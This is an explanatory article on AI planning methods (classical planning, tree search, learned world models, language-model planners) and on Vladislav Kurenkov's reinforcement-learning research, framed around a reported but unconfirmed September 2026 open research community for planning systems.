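# The open research community for AI planning systems announced by Vladislav Kurenkov and Russian colleagues in September 2026

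## What was announced in September 2026

An AI planning system is a program that chooses what to do by predicting the results of different sequences of actions. A route finder does this in a simple way when it compares several routes before the driver sets off. Planning matters most when an early mistake is hard to undo, such as when a robot has to unstack crates in the right order.

In September 2026, Vladislav Kurenkov and a team of Russian scientists reportedly announced an open community for researchers who work on AI planning systems, as an alternative to the closed AI of the large technology companies. The announcement is unconfirmed. Web and news searches in English and Russian found no founding statement or press report of one. The searches did not cover Kurenkov's own website or his X and Telegram accounts, where a small research group would probably publish a statement first, so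 one may well exist.

An agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and then observes again, such as software that controls a warehouse robot or books train tickets on a website. Most current agents run on a model, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as an arm movement. The adjustable numbers in the function are its weights. Training means changing the weights, over very many examples or attempts, until the outputs are good enough to use.

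A policy is the rule or trained network that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. Developers often train a policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for the results of its actions. If the warehouse robot earns a point for every crate it delivers and loses one for every crate it drops, training adjusts the network's weights to make the movements that earned points more likely. The finished policy may work very well without planning, since it can choose the next movement directly from the camera image without comparing possible futures.

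Weights also matter to the dispute with the large companies. Anyone with a model's weights and suitable computers can run and modify the model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through the owner's service, on terms the owner can change.

### The founders' aims

The phrase "open alternative" is second-hand. Without the founders' own text, there is no way to tell which companies they object to, or whether their complaint is about secret weights, unpublished research, prices or something else. The community's name, other founders, backing institutions, funding and conditions for joining are also unknown.

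Even the term "planning systems" is ambiguous. The Russian original may have been about agents or world models (models that predict how a situation will change if a given action is taken), and either could have become "planning" in an English summary. These fields overlap, but a group that builds world models would need different data and attract different members than one that writes scheduling software.

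In an interview from the same weeks for a partner section of the business newspaper *Vedomosti* (Склюев, 2026, *Иван Оселедец*), the mathematician Ivan Oseledets argued that Russia needs its own technology for creating AI models. Oseledets, who is general director of the Russian AI research institute AIRI, said this was because access to foreign systems could disappear, and because using a finished model does not teach anyone how to build the next one. He put Russia a few months behind China, and China about half a year behind the United States, and thought Russia could catch up with China by the end of 2027. He also wanted researchers to look for clever ways of doing advanced work with fewer resources.

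A community of researchers who share their methods would fit that programme, but Oseledets was arguing for national capability, which a country can have with entirely closed models. It would be a mistake to assume that Kurenkov and his colleagues made the September announcement for the same reasons.

### Who Kurenkov is

Vladislav Kurenkov is very probably the reinforcement-learning researcher of that name, although no document yet connects that researcher to the community. The researcher's profile on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data, lists "Reinforcement Learning" as his interest, dunnolab.ai as his website and dunnolab as his only organisation.

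Kurenkov has a continuous publication record. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists several of his reinforcement-learning papers from 2023, most written with Alexander Nikulin and Denis Tarasov. Both were also his co-authors on *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a single model meant to learn new behaviour by trial and error while in use. Six of its seven authors, including Kurenkov, wrote the sequel, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), with eight others. Kurenkov is listed last, the place that machine-learning papers usually give to the senior researcher. He is also listed last on *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2026), which was on the programme of a conference in Montréal in mid-August 2026, weeks before the reported announcement.

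So a Russian-speaking team of roughly the right kind existed at the right time. That is some reason to believe the report, but it does not show that any of these co-authors founded the community. None of the titles mentions planning. The papers are about how agents learn policies, a related subject, so a community for planning research would widen the group's published interests.

Kurenkov has a link with AIRI, but it is loosely documented. The institute's website has a page for the first Vintix paper, which suggests that at least some of its authors worked there in July 2025. The page does not specify which ones, and Kurenkov's Hugging Face profile did not list AIRI in May 2026. There is no sign that AIRI sponsors the community, though the institute's general outlook would not rule this out. AIRI gives its mission as creating "universal artificial intelligence systems that solve real-world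 problems" and invites cooperation from both scientists and business. But an institute that seeks business partners might choose softer words about large companies than the ones attributed to the founders.

### Activity since September

No community members, meetings, papers or code had come to light by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the community's work is hard to recognise without a name. Material from dunnolab is not good evidence that the community is active. Its Vintix II model was already on Hugging Face in spring 2026, months before the community is supposed to have begun, and a later release under the same label could equally be the group's ordinary research.

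## How an AI system plans

A planning program works out in advance what its actions would lead to. To do this, it needs a description of the current situation, a way to predict how each action would change it, and a measure of how good the results are. Its horizon is the number of steps ahead it considers. A warehouse robot with a horizon of one step compares only the immediate results of its possible movements. With a horizon of twenty, it can reject a movement that brings it closer to a crate now but leaves it stuck in a dead end later.

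A policy skips this comparison, but a well-trained one can behave just like a planner for long stretches because its training covered most ordinary situations. The difference tends to show when the goal changes. If someone moves the loading bay, a planner needs only the new location, while a policy trained to reach the old bay may need more training.

Many agents combine the two. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes agents that make fast one-step predictions for routine tasks such as motor control, and simulate several steps only when a task requires comparing sequences of actions. The extra computation can still cost less than real trials. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), by research groups in China and Singapore, notes that real trials are slow, costly and hard to undo, and that they reveal an outcome only after the action.

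In reports of the September announcement, "planning systems" could mean at least four methods, which differ mostly in where their predictions come from.

### Classical planning

In classical planning, people write the predictions by hand. *Business World Model* (2026) traces the approach to Fikes and Nilsson, who in 1971 encoded each action as an operator with preconditions and effects. Preconditions are facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects are the facts that the action makes true or false.

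Suppose a red crate stands on a blue one, a green crate stands beside them on the floor, and the goal is to have blue on green. The robot's arm has two operators:

- **Lift a crate.** The arm must be empty and nothing may stand on the crate. Afterwards the arm holds the crate, and whatever was underneath is clear.
- **Put a crate down.** The arm must hold the crate, and the place where it is to go must be clear. Afterwards the crate stands there and the arm is empty.

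At the start, only the red and green crates can be lifted, because the red crate blocks the blue one. The program works out the situation after each possible action, then the situations that could follow those, and drops any it has already reached. It finds a plan of four actions: lift red, put it on the floor, lift blue, put it on green. The robot could instead put red on green at the second step, but it would then have to move red again, and the job would take six actions. A program that examines all shorter plans before longer ones finds the four-action plan first.

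If the operators are correct, the plan is certain to work, and a person can check it line by line. But somebody has to write the operators, and they cover only what the writer thought of. For example, if the plan includes no facts about handles, it will fail when a crate has a broken one.

Another difficulty is that the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. Three crates can stand on the floor in 13 arrangements, and ten crates in about 59 million. Practical planners therefore search first from the situations that seem closest to the goal. They can estimate the distance by counting the actions needed if no action ever undid an earlier one.

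### Tree search

Tree search deals with the same growth in possibilities. It suits games and other problems where the program can simulate the next situation but has no clear list of facts to aim for. The present situation is the root of the tree. Each possible action leads to a branch, and each branch divides again at the next step. The program scores the situations at the ends of the branches, passes the scores back to the root, and picks the action with the best prospects.

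A robot that can turn left, turn right or drive forward can choose from 3 actions at each step. Over 5 steps, that makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible sequences, and a computer can check all of them. Over 20 steps there are about 3.5 billion, and each needs its own predictions.

Monte Carlo tree search builds only part of the tree. The program follows promising branches down from the root, adds one new situation at the end, estimates its value, and updates the average score of every branch it followed. It may estimate the value by playing on at random or by using a trained network. The program repeats these steps from the root, usually thousands of times.

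It also has to give neglected branches a chance. A common rule picks the branch with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of visits to that branch, and c sets how much the program explores. Take c = 1 and a situation with 100 visits. A branch that averages 0.6 over 80 visits gets 0.84, while one that averages 0.5 over only 5 visits gets 1.46. The program tries the second branch next, because five visits are too few to write it off. As the visits mount up, the bonus shrinks and the averages decide.

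Programmers can give a chess system the rules for predicting the next position, but nobody can write down such rules for a cluttered warehouse. A system can instead learn them from data, as MuZero did. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents MuZero as a planning-oriented example of an explicit world model, which has a separate, learned mechanism for predicting the effects of actions.

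### Planning with a learned world model

Written as a formula, a world model's prediction of the next state is f(state, action), where the state is the model's description of the situation. Developers train f on recordings of states, actions and what followed. Planning then becomes a problem of maximisation. Choose the actions a_0, a_1, …, a_(H−1) that maximise

r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_(H−1), a_(H−1)), where s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t).

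Here s_0 is the current state, H is the horizon, and r is the predicted reward at each step. Only s_0 is observed, and each later state is predicted from the one before it.

The state can be an image or a more compact internal description. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a disagreement over which a model should predict. Video generators predict what a camera would see. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of that approach, argues that a model should predict a compact description because reproducing every pixel wastes capacity on details such as lighting. The Shanghai team agrees that exact pixels are not the goal, but thinks reconstructed images are useful for checking what a compact description has lost.

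Whatever f predicts, the planner still cannot test 3.5 billion sequences. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997 for estimating the chances of rare events, is a popular shortcut. For the robot with three actions and a horizon of 20, it could run like this:

1. Give left, right and forward equal odds at each of the 20 steps, and sample 200 sequences.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and add up the predicted rewards.
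3. Keep the best 20 sequences.
4. Refit the odds to them. If 14 of the 20 begin with "forward", the odds of starting with "forward" become 0.7. The other steps get new odds in the same way.
5. Sample 200 new sequences from the new odds and repeat, say for five rounds in all.
6. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe what really happened, and plan again from there.

That takes 1,000 sequences, or 20,000 predicted steps. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a joint, the program refits the mean and spread of a bell curve instead of a set of odds. The method can miss the best sequence, and it can fail when there are two good options. If the robot could pass a pillar on either side, for example, half of the best sequences may go left and half right, and their average runs into the pillar.

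Replanning after each step matters as much as the search. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the same loop in LeCun's proposed design for autonomous machines. The machine simulates candidate actions, scores the possible futures, carries out one step of the best plan and then replans with new observations.

Replanning is necessary because small errors add up. Suppose each predicted step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The whole prediction is then right about 90% of the time over 5 steps (0.98^5), but only about 67% of the time over 20 (0.98^20). A longer horizon therefore lets the robot see dead ends sooner, but makes its predictions less reliable. Real errors are rarely independent. A wrong position at step 3 usually makes step 4 wrong too, though many other errors, such as a shadow in the wrong place, don't affect which action the robot chooses. Replanning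 replaces doubtful predictions with new observations after every action, but it cannot undo damage the first action has already done.

DINO-WM, which Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, shows how the parts work together. An existing vision network turned each camera image into a grid of numerical features. Zhou and colleagues trained a world model on recorded behaviour to predict the next grid from the current one and an action. The user supplied a picture of the goal, and the cross-entropy method searched for actions whose predicted result came closest to it. The same model could be used for new goals without further training. The tasks were simulated and fairly small, such as navigating a maze or pushing a T-shaped block into place.

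### Good pictures and good decisions

Video generators have become much more realistic since then, but *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that they have become better for planning at the same rate.

The tasks included kicking a simulated ball towards a line in a gusty wind, pushing a block with a simulated robot arm, and pushing blocks around a table, in simulation and in video of real robots. For each scene, a world model generated a video predicting the result of each candidate action, and the planner compared these results. Most tests used a small video model of 28 million weights, with 20 repeats. The tests measured success by regret, the gap between the best available action and the chosen one, scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random action averages 1.

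They also varied the share of non-default actions in the training videos, setting it to 25%, 5% or 0.5%. This matters because a planner may pick an action that is rare in the training data, and a model can still generate a sharp video of it.

Image quality, measured by comparing generated frames with real ones, had almost no relation to regret within any one trained model (a correlation of about −0.03). On the simulated table task, the 22% of decisions with the best image quality had higher regret than the rest (0.49 against 0.26). The ordinary world model made more realistic videos than Kim and colleagues' improved version, but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

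Their alternative is a test they call a certificate. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted advantage of the planner's choice over another action. The penalty is the model's estimated error multiplied by a measure of how differently the training data covers the two choices. With invented numbers, a predicted advantage of 0.3 and an error of 0.1 would pass if the coverage measure were 2 (0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1) and fail if it were 5 (0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2). In practice the test allows a small tolerance. On the simulated table task, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others.

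A failed test also gives some guidance on what to fix. The full procedure, CURE, may give more weight to rare actions in training, simulate each option more often, or collect new videos where coverage is poor. Averaged over four of the tasks, it gave these results, with the strongest rival method for comparison:

| Share of training videos without the default action | Regret, ordinary world model | Regret, cautious planner using ten world models | Regret, CURE |
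|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The improvement over the strongest rival is therefore moderate. Scores in the top row are poor because the ordinary model, with so few examples, was wrong about the actions themselves. Extra search did not help it on the table task, where regret went from 0.75 to 0.77 as the planner scored more than 16 candidate actions. With 5% coverage, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut regret from 0.45 to 0.30. At the lowest level of coverage, collecting 300 videos where coverage was missing cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29.

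In this work, "planning" means only choosing one action per scene and keeping to it for the whole video, so the results do not measure how errors build up over a sequence of separate choices. Longer sequences probably would not make realistic videos a better guide, since they give a planner more chances to reach situations the data does not cover, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### Language models that write plans

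A language model can write a plan without a separate simulator. It might break down a request to book a train that arrives before noon on Friday into searching the timetable, choosing a train, entering the passenger's details and paying. The agent built around the model runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. If the morning train is full, the model rewrites the remaining steps and continues. This is also replanning, but the state is described in text instead of numbers.

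This method is convenient because nobody has to write operators or record videos of a robot. But it doesn't guarantee that the model has worked out what each step would lead to. The model can produce a sensible-looking list that puts payment before the passenger's details, just because both steps often appear in such lists. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) cites several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models planned much worse as problems became more complex. Those models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but they explain why researchers began to pair language models with outside search programs.

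In one such arrangement, the language model writes the world model as code, and an ordinary search program does the planning. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) includes instructions that tell agents playing unfamiliar games to write a program that reproduces the game's rules and a planner that finds actions leading to a chosen state. The instructions forbid route-finding outside the written model and suggest that a simple search will usually be enough once the rules are right.

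*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared planning with code to planning with a language model's direct predictions on a single simulated task. A planner that used the code to look three steps ahead scored 7.5, the same as a planner with access to the true rules, and took 0.03 seconds. A simple reactive rule scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted each next state, the planner looked only two steps ahead to limit computation, took 86 seconds and scored 0.0.

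That last score may be unfair to the language model. Whenever the program could not read a reply as a valid state, it assumed that nothing had changed, so formatting errors could account for some of the failure. The paper concludes that, whatever the causes, planning with an unverified model is worse than not planning. One task is weak evidence for such a general rule, but other work supports it. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), two existing methods of giving language agents a world model often did worse than giving them none.

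The paper's own system, WorldEvolver, did only slightly better. Without its option to ignore doubtful predictions, it beat the agent with no world model in four of eight settings. The largest gain was from 42.2% to 48.9% of tasks completed, on text-based science experiments. The smallest was from 23.9% to 24.6%, on household tasks, a difference of one task if the test had the usual 134. Letting the agent ignore doubtful predictions gave an equal or better result in every setting.

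Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, tried to build the predictions into the language model. Before each action, their model writes a short forecast of what will happen and estimates, as a percentage, how likely its current plan is to succeed. They found that teaching this format at the end of training led the model to write plausible forecasts without learning to predict. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored slightly lower on search questions than a model trained without forecasts (37.4 against 38.2).

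They therefore added the forecasts earlier. The training had three stages:

1. **Learning to predict.** They took a very large collection of recorded agent behaviour, 200 billion tokens (pieces of text) in all, and inserted summaries of what happened next at random points. Another language model estimated the chance of success at each point.
2. **Learning the format.** They trained the model on a smaller, filtered set of examples to write a forecast before it acts.
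3. **Learning from results.** Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, forecasts whose key points came true, and accurate confidence.

The reward for confidence is I − (q − I)², where q is the model's estimated chance of success and I is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that outputs 90% receives 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. If it outputs 20% and fails, it receives −0.04. The penalty for overconfidence matters because the system also uses the model's confidence as a reward for each step, which would otherwise encourage high confidence about everything.

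The finished model, with 2 billion weights, averaged 50.6 on seven sets of search questions. The strongest rival method averaged 48.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 46.1. On three years of a hard American school mathematics competition, the model solved an average of 29.5% of problems per attempt, against 28.6% for the rival. With 30 attempts at each problem, the model solved 60.0% at least once, against 57.8% for the rival, a difference of two problems out of 90.

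The search results are good evidence that forecasts help a small model if it learns to predict before it learns the format. The early training alone does not explain the improvement, because a model with that training but no forecasts scored 45.2 after reinforcement learning, slightly below the score from ordinary training. The mathematics results are too close to add much evidence. Whether this is planning in the full sense is debatable, since the model writes one forecast for the plan it already has, without comparing several, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim full "what-if" reasoning.

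### The dispute over explicit world models

Researchers disagree about whether a planner needs an explicit world model or whether a large enough policy will learn what it needs to know about the world on its own. They disagree partly because the term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for video generators, simulators and several other things, and that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit world model.

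The best case for a separate world model is that it can be reused and checked. *Embodied AI Agents* argues that a policy trained by imitation can only copy the behavior in its training data, and that reinforcement learning needs trial and error in the real world, while a world model lets an agent plan for a new situation without retraining. An engineer can also use a separate model to predict what would happen after an action that the robot did not take, and compare the prediction with a recording. The certificate in CURE depends on such predictions. Finding out which prediction is wrong is much harder when the predictions are hidden in a policy's weights.

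*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals over several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper also shows how to recover an approximate model from the agent's choices. Roughly, the agent chooses between goals that depend on the same uncertain event, such as whether a crate will slip, and its choice shows which outcome its behaviour treats as more likely. Enough of these choices give an estimate of the event's probability. The better the agent performs and the more complex its goals, the more accurate the recovered model has to be.

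The original proof covered a restricted kind of agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended it to agents that see only part of their surroundings and agents that act partly at random, although the models recovered from partly random agents are less accurate. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) mentions experimental evidence too, from navigation agents that appeared to form internal maps nobody had built into them.

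If good policies learn a world model anyway, building a second one seems wasteful, and several of the language-agent results show that a bad one does harm. Developers could instead put their resources into more varied training and let the internal model form by itself. Kurenkov's published papers describe a similar approach, in which policies are trained to improve at new tasks from the experience in their input.

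However, the theorem shows only that the information is present in a capable agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to compare possible futures before acting. It also assumes an agent that is already good at many goals, and doesn't address how to produce one most efficiently. A team with a few thousand robot recordings may find a separate model far easier to train than a policy general enough for the theorem to apply.

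Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between the planner that used the ordinary world model and four standard methods of learning a policy. With 25% coverage, the planner's regret was 0.13, against 0.34 for the best of the four, and with 5% coverage it was 0.26 against 0.50. With only 0.5% coverage, the best policies did slightly better than the planner, at 0.66 against 0.69. Comparing actions at the moment of decision helped a great deal, but only when the world model had been trained on enough of them.

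## Kurenkov's earlier research and the tools it released

No document confirms that the reinforcement-learning researcher Vladislav Kurenkov founded the community. His published work shows what he could contribute to such a community, but inferring its programme from that work would be guesswork.

The earliest papers that dblp lists for Kurenkov, from 2019 and 2020, are about agents that follow instructions with several goals and about controlling a hopping robot. His page in the author database csauthors lists at least 24 papers up to 2025. A few are far from robotics, such as one on the forces between atoms. Most of the others are about offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recordings of earlier behaviour, or in-context reinforcement learning, which trains an agent that can keep improving after its weights are fixed.

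The papers also make his link with AIRI clearer than the institute's website does. He and his co-authors built their first tools at Tinkoff, a Russian bank now called T-Bank. The first Vintix paper, from 2025, lists him at AIRI and Innopolis University, gives him an AIRI email address and credits the work to dunnolab.ai. Vintix II, from spring 2026, lists him and several colleagues under "AXXX" instead of AIRI. AXXX could be a new employer or a new name for AIRI.

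### Learning from recordings

A robot that learns by trial and error may drop many crates before it works well. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training on recordings of people, older programs or other robots instead of new trials.

The simplest way to use recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy them, mistakes included. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better by using the recorded rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards

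r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′.

That maximum causes the main difficulty. Suppose three actions are each really worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The estimates are right on average, but their maximum is 7 unless all three are too low, so it averages 6.5. Training then passes the inflated value back to earlier steps. An agent that can experiment will try the overvalued action, get less than it expected and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't do that, and it is most likely to overvalue actions that are missing from the recordings, because its estimates are worst for those.

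The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. In a simple version, the policy chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − β × (a − recorded action)²

where β sets how strongly it sticks to the data. Take β = 1, a recorded movement with an estimated value of 5, and an untried movement two units away with an estimated value of 8. The untried movement gets 8 − 4 = 4, so the policy prefers the recorded one. If β is too high, the method becomes behavioural cloning again.

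Comparing such methods is hard because small programming details can change the results. Tarasov, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) released CORL, a library that puts each method in a single file so readers can see every detail that affects performance. They also tested the methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded tasks, and published the results for others to reuse.

### Katakomba and the game of NetHack

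NetHack is a text-based dungeon game that generates new levels for each game, and one game can last 100,000 steps. The best NetHack program in 2023 was AutoAscend, which follows hand-written rules. Another group had already published a large dataset of AutoAscend's games, but few researchers in offline reinforcement learning were using it.

Kurenkov, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *Katakomba*, blamed practical obstacles. The existing software was hard to install, they could not reproduce its published scores in a reasonable time, and anyone who wanted part of the data had to download all 90 GB. They divided the recordings into 38 datasets by the type of character played, averaging 680 games and 1.3 GB each. They also stored the data in a form that loads faster when held in memory. Loading the largest batches they tested took 14 milliseconds this way, compared with 372 milliseconds for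 the original format after they corrected the order of its entries. Holding the data in memory takes at least 51 GB, though, and reading the compressed files directly took 2.4 seconds.

They then tested behavioural cloning and four offline methods on every dataset, with three training runs each and 50 games per run. On a scale where AutoAscend's average is 100, every method averaged below 6. Most runs never got past the first level of the dungeon, and only about 5% of games reached a score of around 20.

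REM was the only method with nothing to keep it close to the recorded behaviour, and it scored zero, as expected from the overvaluation problem. None of the other three offline methods did clearly better than plain copying, and Kurenkov and colleagues suspected that these methods were mostly copying too. The best settings the researchers found gave more weight to staying near the data.

Katakomba's useful result was a hard test that others could run, rather than a better player. The test has a low ceiling because AutoAscend itself gets no deeper than two levels in half of its games. The datasets also lack the information needed to test agents separately on seen and unseen dungeons.

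### How an agent can improve with fixed weights

An offline policy normally stops learning when training ends. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context reinforcement learning, in which agents use extra input, such as a record of their own observations and actions, to solve new tasks without any change to their weights.

Michael Laskin and colleagues showed one way to produce it in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). Algorithm distillation has three steps:

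1. **Record.** Train an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on each of many tasks and keep everything it does, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
2. **Imitate.** Train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next action from the history so far, including the rewards.
3. **Use.** Put the transformer in a new task with an empty history, and add each observation, action and reward to its input as it goes.

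For example, a loading bay might be hidden in one of a warehouse's four corners, with the corner varying between recorded histories. To predict the actions well, the transformer has to use the rewards in each history to work out which corners have already failed, because memorising one corner won't work. In a new warehouse, a failed trip to the north-west corner goes into the transformer's input, and the most likely continuation is a trip to a different corner, whereas after a successful trip it is to go straight back to the same one.

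The recordings must therefore show improvement, because a set of expert runs would contain no failures to recover from. The recordings must also cover many tasks. In one simple test, an agent had to find two squares on a 9 × 9 grid, and it needed to see about 2,000 combinations of goals before it began to adapt to new ones.

Recording thousands of complete learning histories takes a lot of computation, so Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024) created artificial ones in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*. They took a trained policy and mixed in random actions, starting with only random actions and gradually reducing their share, so that the recording looked like an agent improving. Even when they used only mediocre policies, the resulting agent did twice as well as the best of them.

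A rival method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, needs no record of improvement. Each training example contains a situation, the best action for it, and a shuffled sample of experience from the same task. The transformer learns to infer the task from the sample and act accordingly. Its choices vary widely when it has little experience, because many tasks are still possible, and become more consistent as it gets more. However, somebody has to supply the best actions for the training examples.

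### The XLand tools

By 2023, DeepMind had trained an agent called Ada to adapt quickly to new tasks in XLand, a large simulated world. One training run took five weeks, and outsiders could not use XLand. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built XLand-MiniGrid, a much simpler world based on the same principle, and published the code. Of Kurenkov's earlier work, this comes closest to the reported aim of an open alternative to closed company research.

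Each task in XLand-MiniGrid takes place on a grid and has a hidden goal and rules. In one example, an agent that puts a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a single red circle, which it then has to put next to a green circle. If it first puts the purple square next to a yellow circle, it can no longer solve the task in that attempt. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to discover the goal and rules by experiment.

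The release included sets of one to three million tasks at four levels of variety. The simulation runs on graphics processors (GPUs) at millions of steps per second, so a university group could run experiments that would take far too long in most other simulated worlds.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used XLand-MiniGrid to make *XLand-100B*, a public dataset for in-context learning with enough tasks and complete learning histories, which existing datasets lacked. They first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible, because untrained agents often earned no reward on the hardest tasks. They then hid the rules, trained the agent further on about 30,000 separate tasks and recorded its progress. After they dropped tasks where the final result was poor or a computer had crashed, the dataset contained 28,876 tasks, 2.5 billion episodes (complete attempts) and about 113 billion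 steps.

The work took 50,000 GPU hours, about 260 days on a machine with eight GPUs. Because the group published the result, others don't have to repeat the computation. The compressed files total 326 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

The first agents trained on the data were weak. On 1,024 new tasks of the simplest kind, algorithm distillation raised the average score from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes, while the agents that generated the simple dataset had averaged 0.915 by the end of their training. On the main dataset, the transformer improved on simple tasks but struggled as the number of rules grew, even on tasks from its training data. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer failed even on the simplest tasks. Nikulin and colleagues attributed this to the agent's limited view. That is plausible, since the method shuffles the experience and so removes the order of events,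 which an agent with a limited view needs to remember what it has just passed.

They also acknowledge that every task has the same underlying structure and possible actions, and that all the recordings are from single rooms. Many histories begin with high scores because of the earlier training, so they show less improvement than the method ideally needs.

### Vintix

Vintix was an attempt to move in-context learning from grids to simulated robots and machines. Polubarov and colleagues trained the first version by algorithm distillation on 87 tasks in four families, including robot arms, two-handed manipulation and industrial control. The model had 300 million weights, and the data contained about 223 million steps.

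Real learning histories would have cost too much here too, so they adapted the noise method to continuous movements. Each recorded action is

(1 − ε) × expert action + ε × random action

with ε falling from 1 to 0. If the expert would turn a joint by 10° and the random choice is −30°, the robot turns it by −10° when ε is 0.5 and by 6° when ε is 0.1.

Starting with an empty history, the model improved over repeated episodes on its training tasks until it performed nearly as well as the expert policies. It also handled small changes, such as gravity 10% stronger or weaker than in training. It mostly failed on new tasks. Its better results included 47% of the expert's score at unlocking a door and 31% at a two-handed door task. It did no better than random actions at picking objects from a bin, and worse than random at a task with a kettle.

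For Vintix II, Polubarov and colleagues changed both the data and the method. The new dataset has 209 training tasks in ten families, and the additions include driving and the control of heating and energy use in buildings. It contains 710 million steps, 3.2 times as many as before. They set aside 46 tasks for testing. The model has 928 million weights.

They also switched to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and changed how it produces an action. Earlier versions for continuous movements described the possible actions with a single bell curve, which does badly when there are two good options, such as the two ways round a pillar. Vintix II uses flow matching. During training, the program draws a random point x₀, takes the expert's action a*, and marks a point part of the way between them:

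x_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × a*

The network learns to predict the direction a* − x₀ from there. After training, the agent starts from a random point and follows the predicted directions to an action. Different starting points can lead to different good actions, such as going left or right of the pillar, rather than to an average of them.

In the main test, the model received 2,500 steps of expert behaviour on each of the 46 new tasks. A score of 0% matches random actions and 100% matches the expert. The model scored 102% on driving, 100% on a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% on two families of building-energy tasks. It improved on the first Vintix by 63% on new robot-arm tasks, 17% on two-handed manipulation, and 4% on simulated bodies with altered physics. REGENT, a competing model that looks up similar examples as it runs, was 8.2% behind on the robot-arm tasks, but that comparison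 covered only five tasks.

An agent given expert examples can copy them, which is much easier than learning from rewards alone. Without examples, Vintix II did about as well as with them in eight of the ten families, but clearly worse on new robot-arm and two-handed tasks. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at using what they know but still poor at exploring.

Much of the progress may come from the wider range of training tasks, since the paper changes the data, the model's size and the method together. The test tasks are also new only in a narrow sense, because all 46 belong to the ten families used in training. The model has separate input and output parts for each group of tasks that shares the same measurements and controls, so connecting it to an entirely unfamiliar machine would require building and training new parts.

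Vintix II may also have too little training data. It was trained on fewer steps than it has weights, while studies of language models recommend about 20 pieces of text per weight. Nobody has established that this ratio applies to Vintix II, but if it did, the model would need about 18.6 billion steps, 26 times what it had. The XLand-100B dataset is large enough but covers only one kind of world.

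### Actions from unlabelled video

Another way to deal with the shortage is to learn from video, which is plentiful but doesn't include the commands a robot received. A latent action model is meant to infer them. One network looks at two successive frames and compresses the change between them into a short code, the latent action. Another network uses the first frame and the code to predict the second frame. Training adjusts both networks to make the prediction accurate. The code has to be short because otherwise the first network could copy the whole second frame into it. A policy then learns to imitate the codes, and learns from a small number of labelled examples which real command each code stands for.

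This works in clean videos where only the robot moves. If someone walks past behind it, the code has to describe the walking as well. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues found that a standard method, LAPO, performed poorly in such scenes. Their simple changes doubled its performance but did not fully solve the problem. Performance improved greatly when they used real action labels for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes.

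Many videos, such as those filmed from a person's own viewpoint, have no labels. In *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a way to avoid using labels at that stage. They first trained models on videos with distractions to predict a clean version of the next frame. Performance recovered almost completely, so the problem was what the model had to predict.

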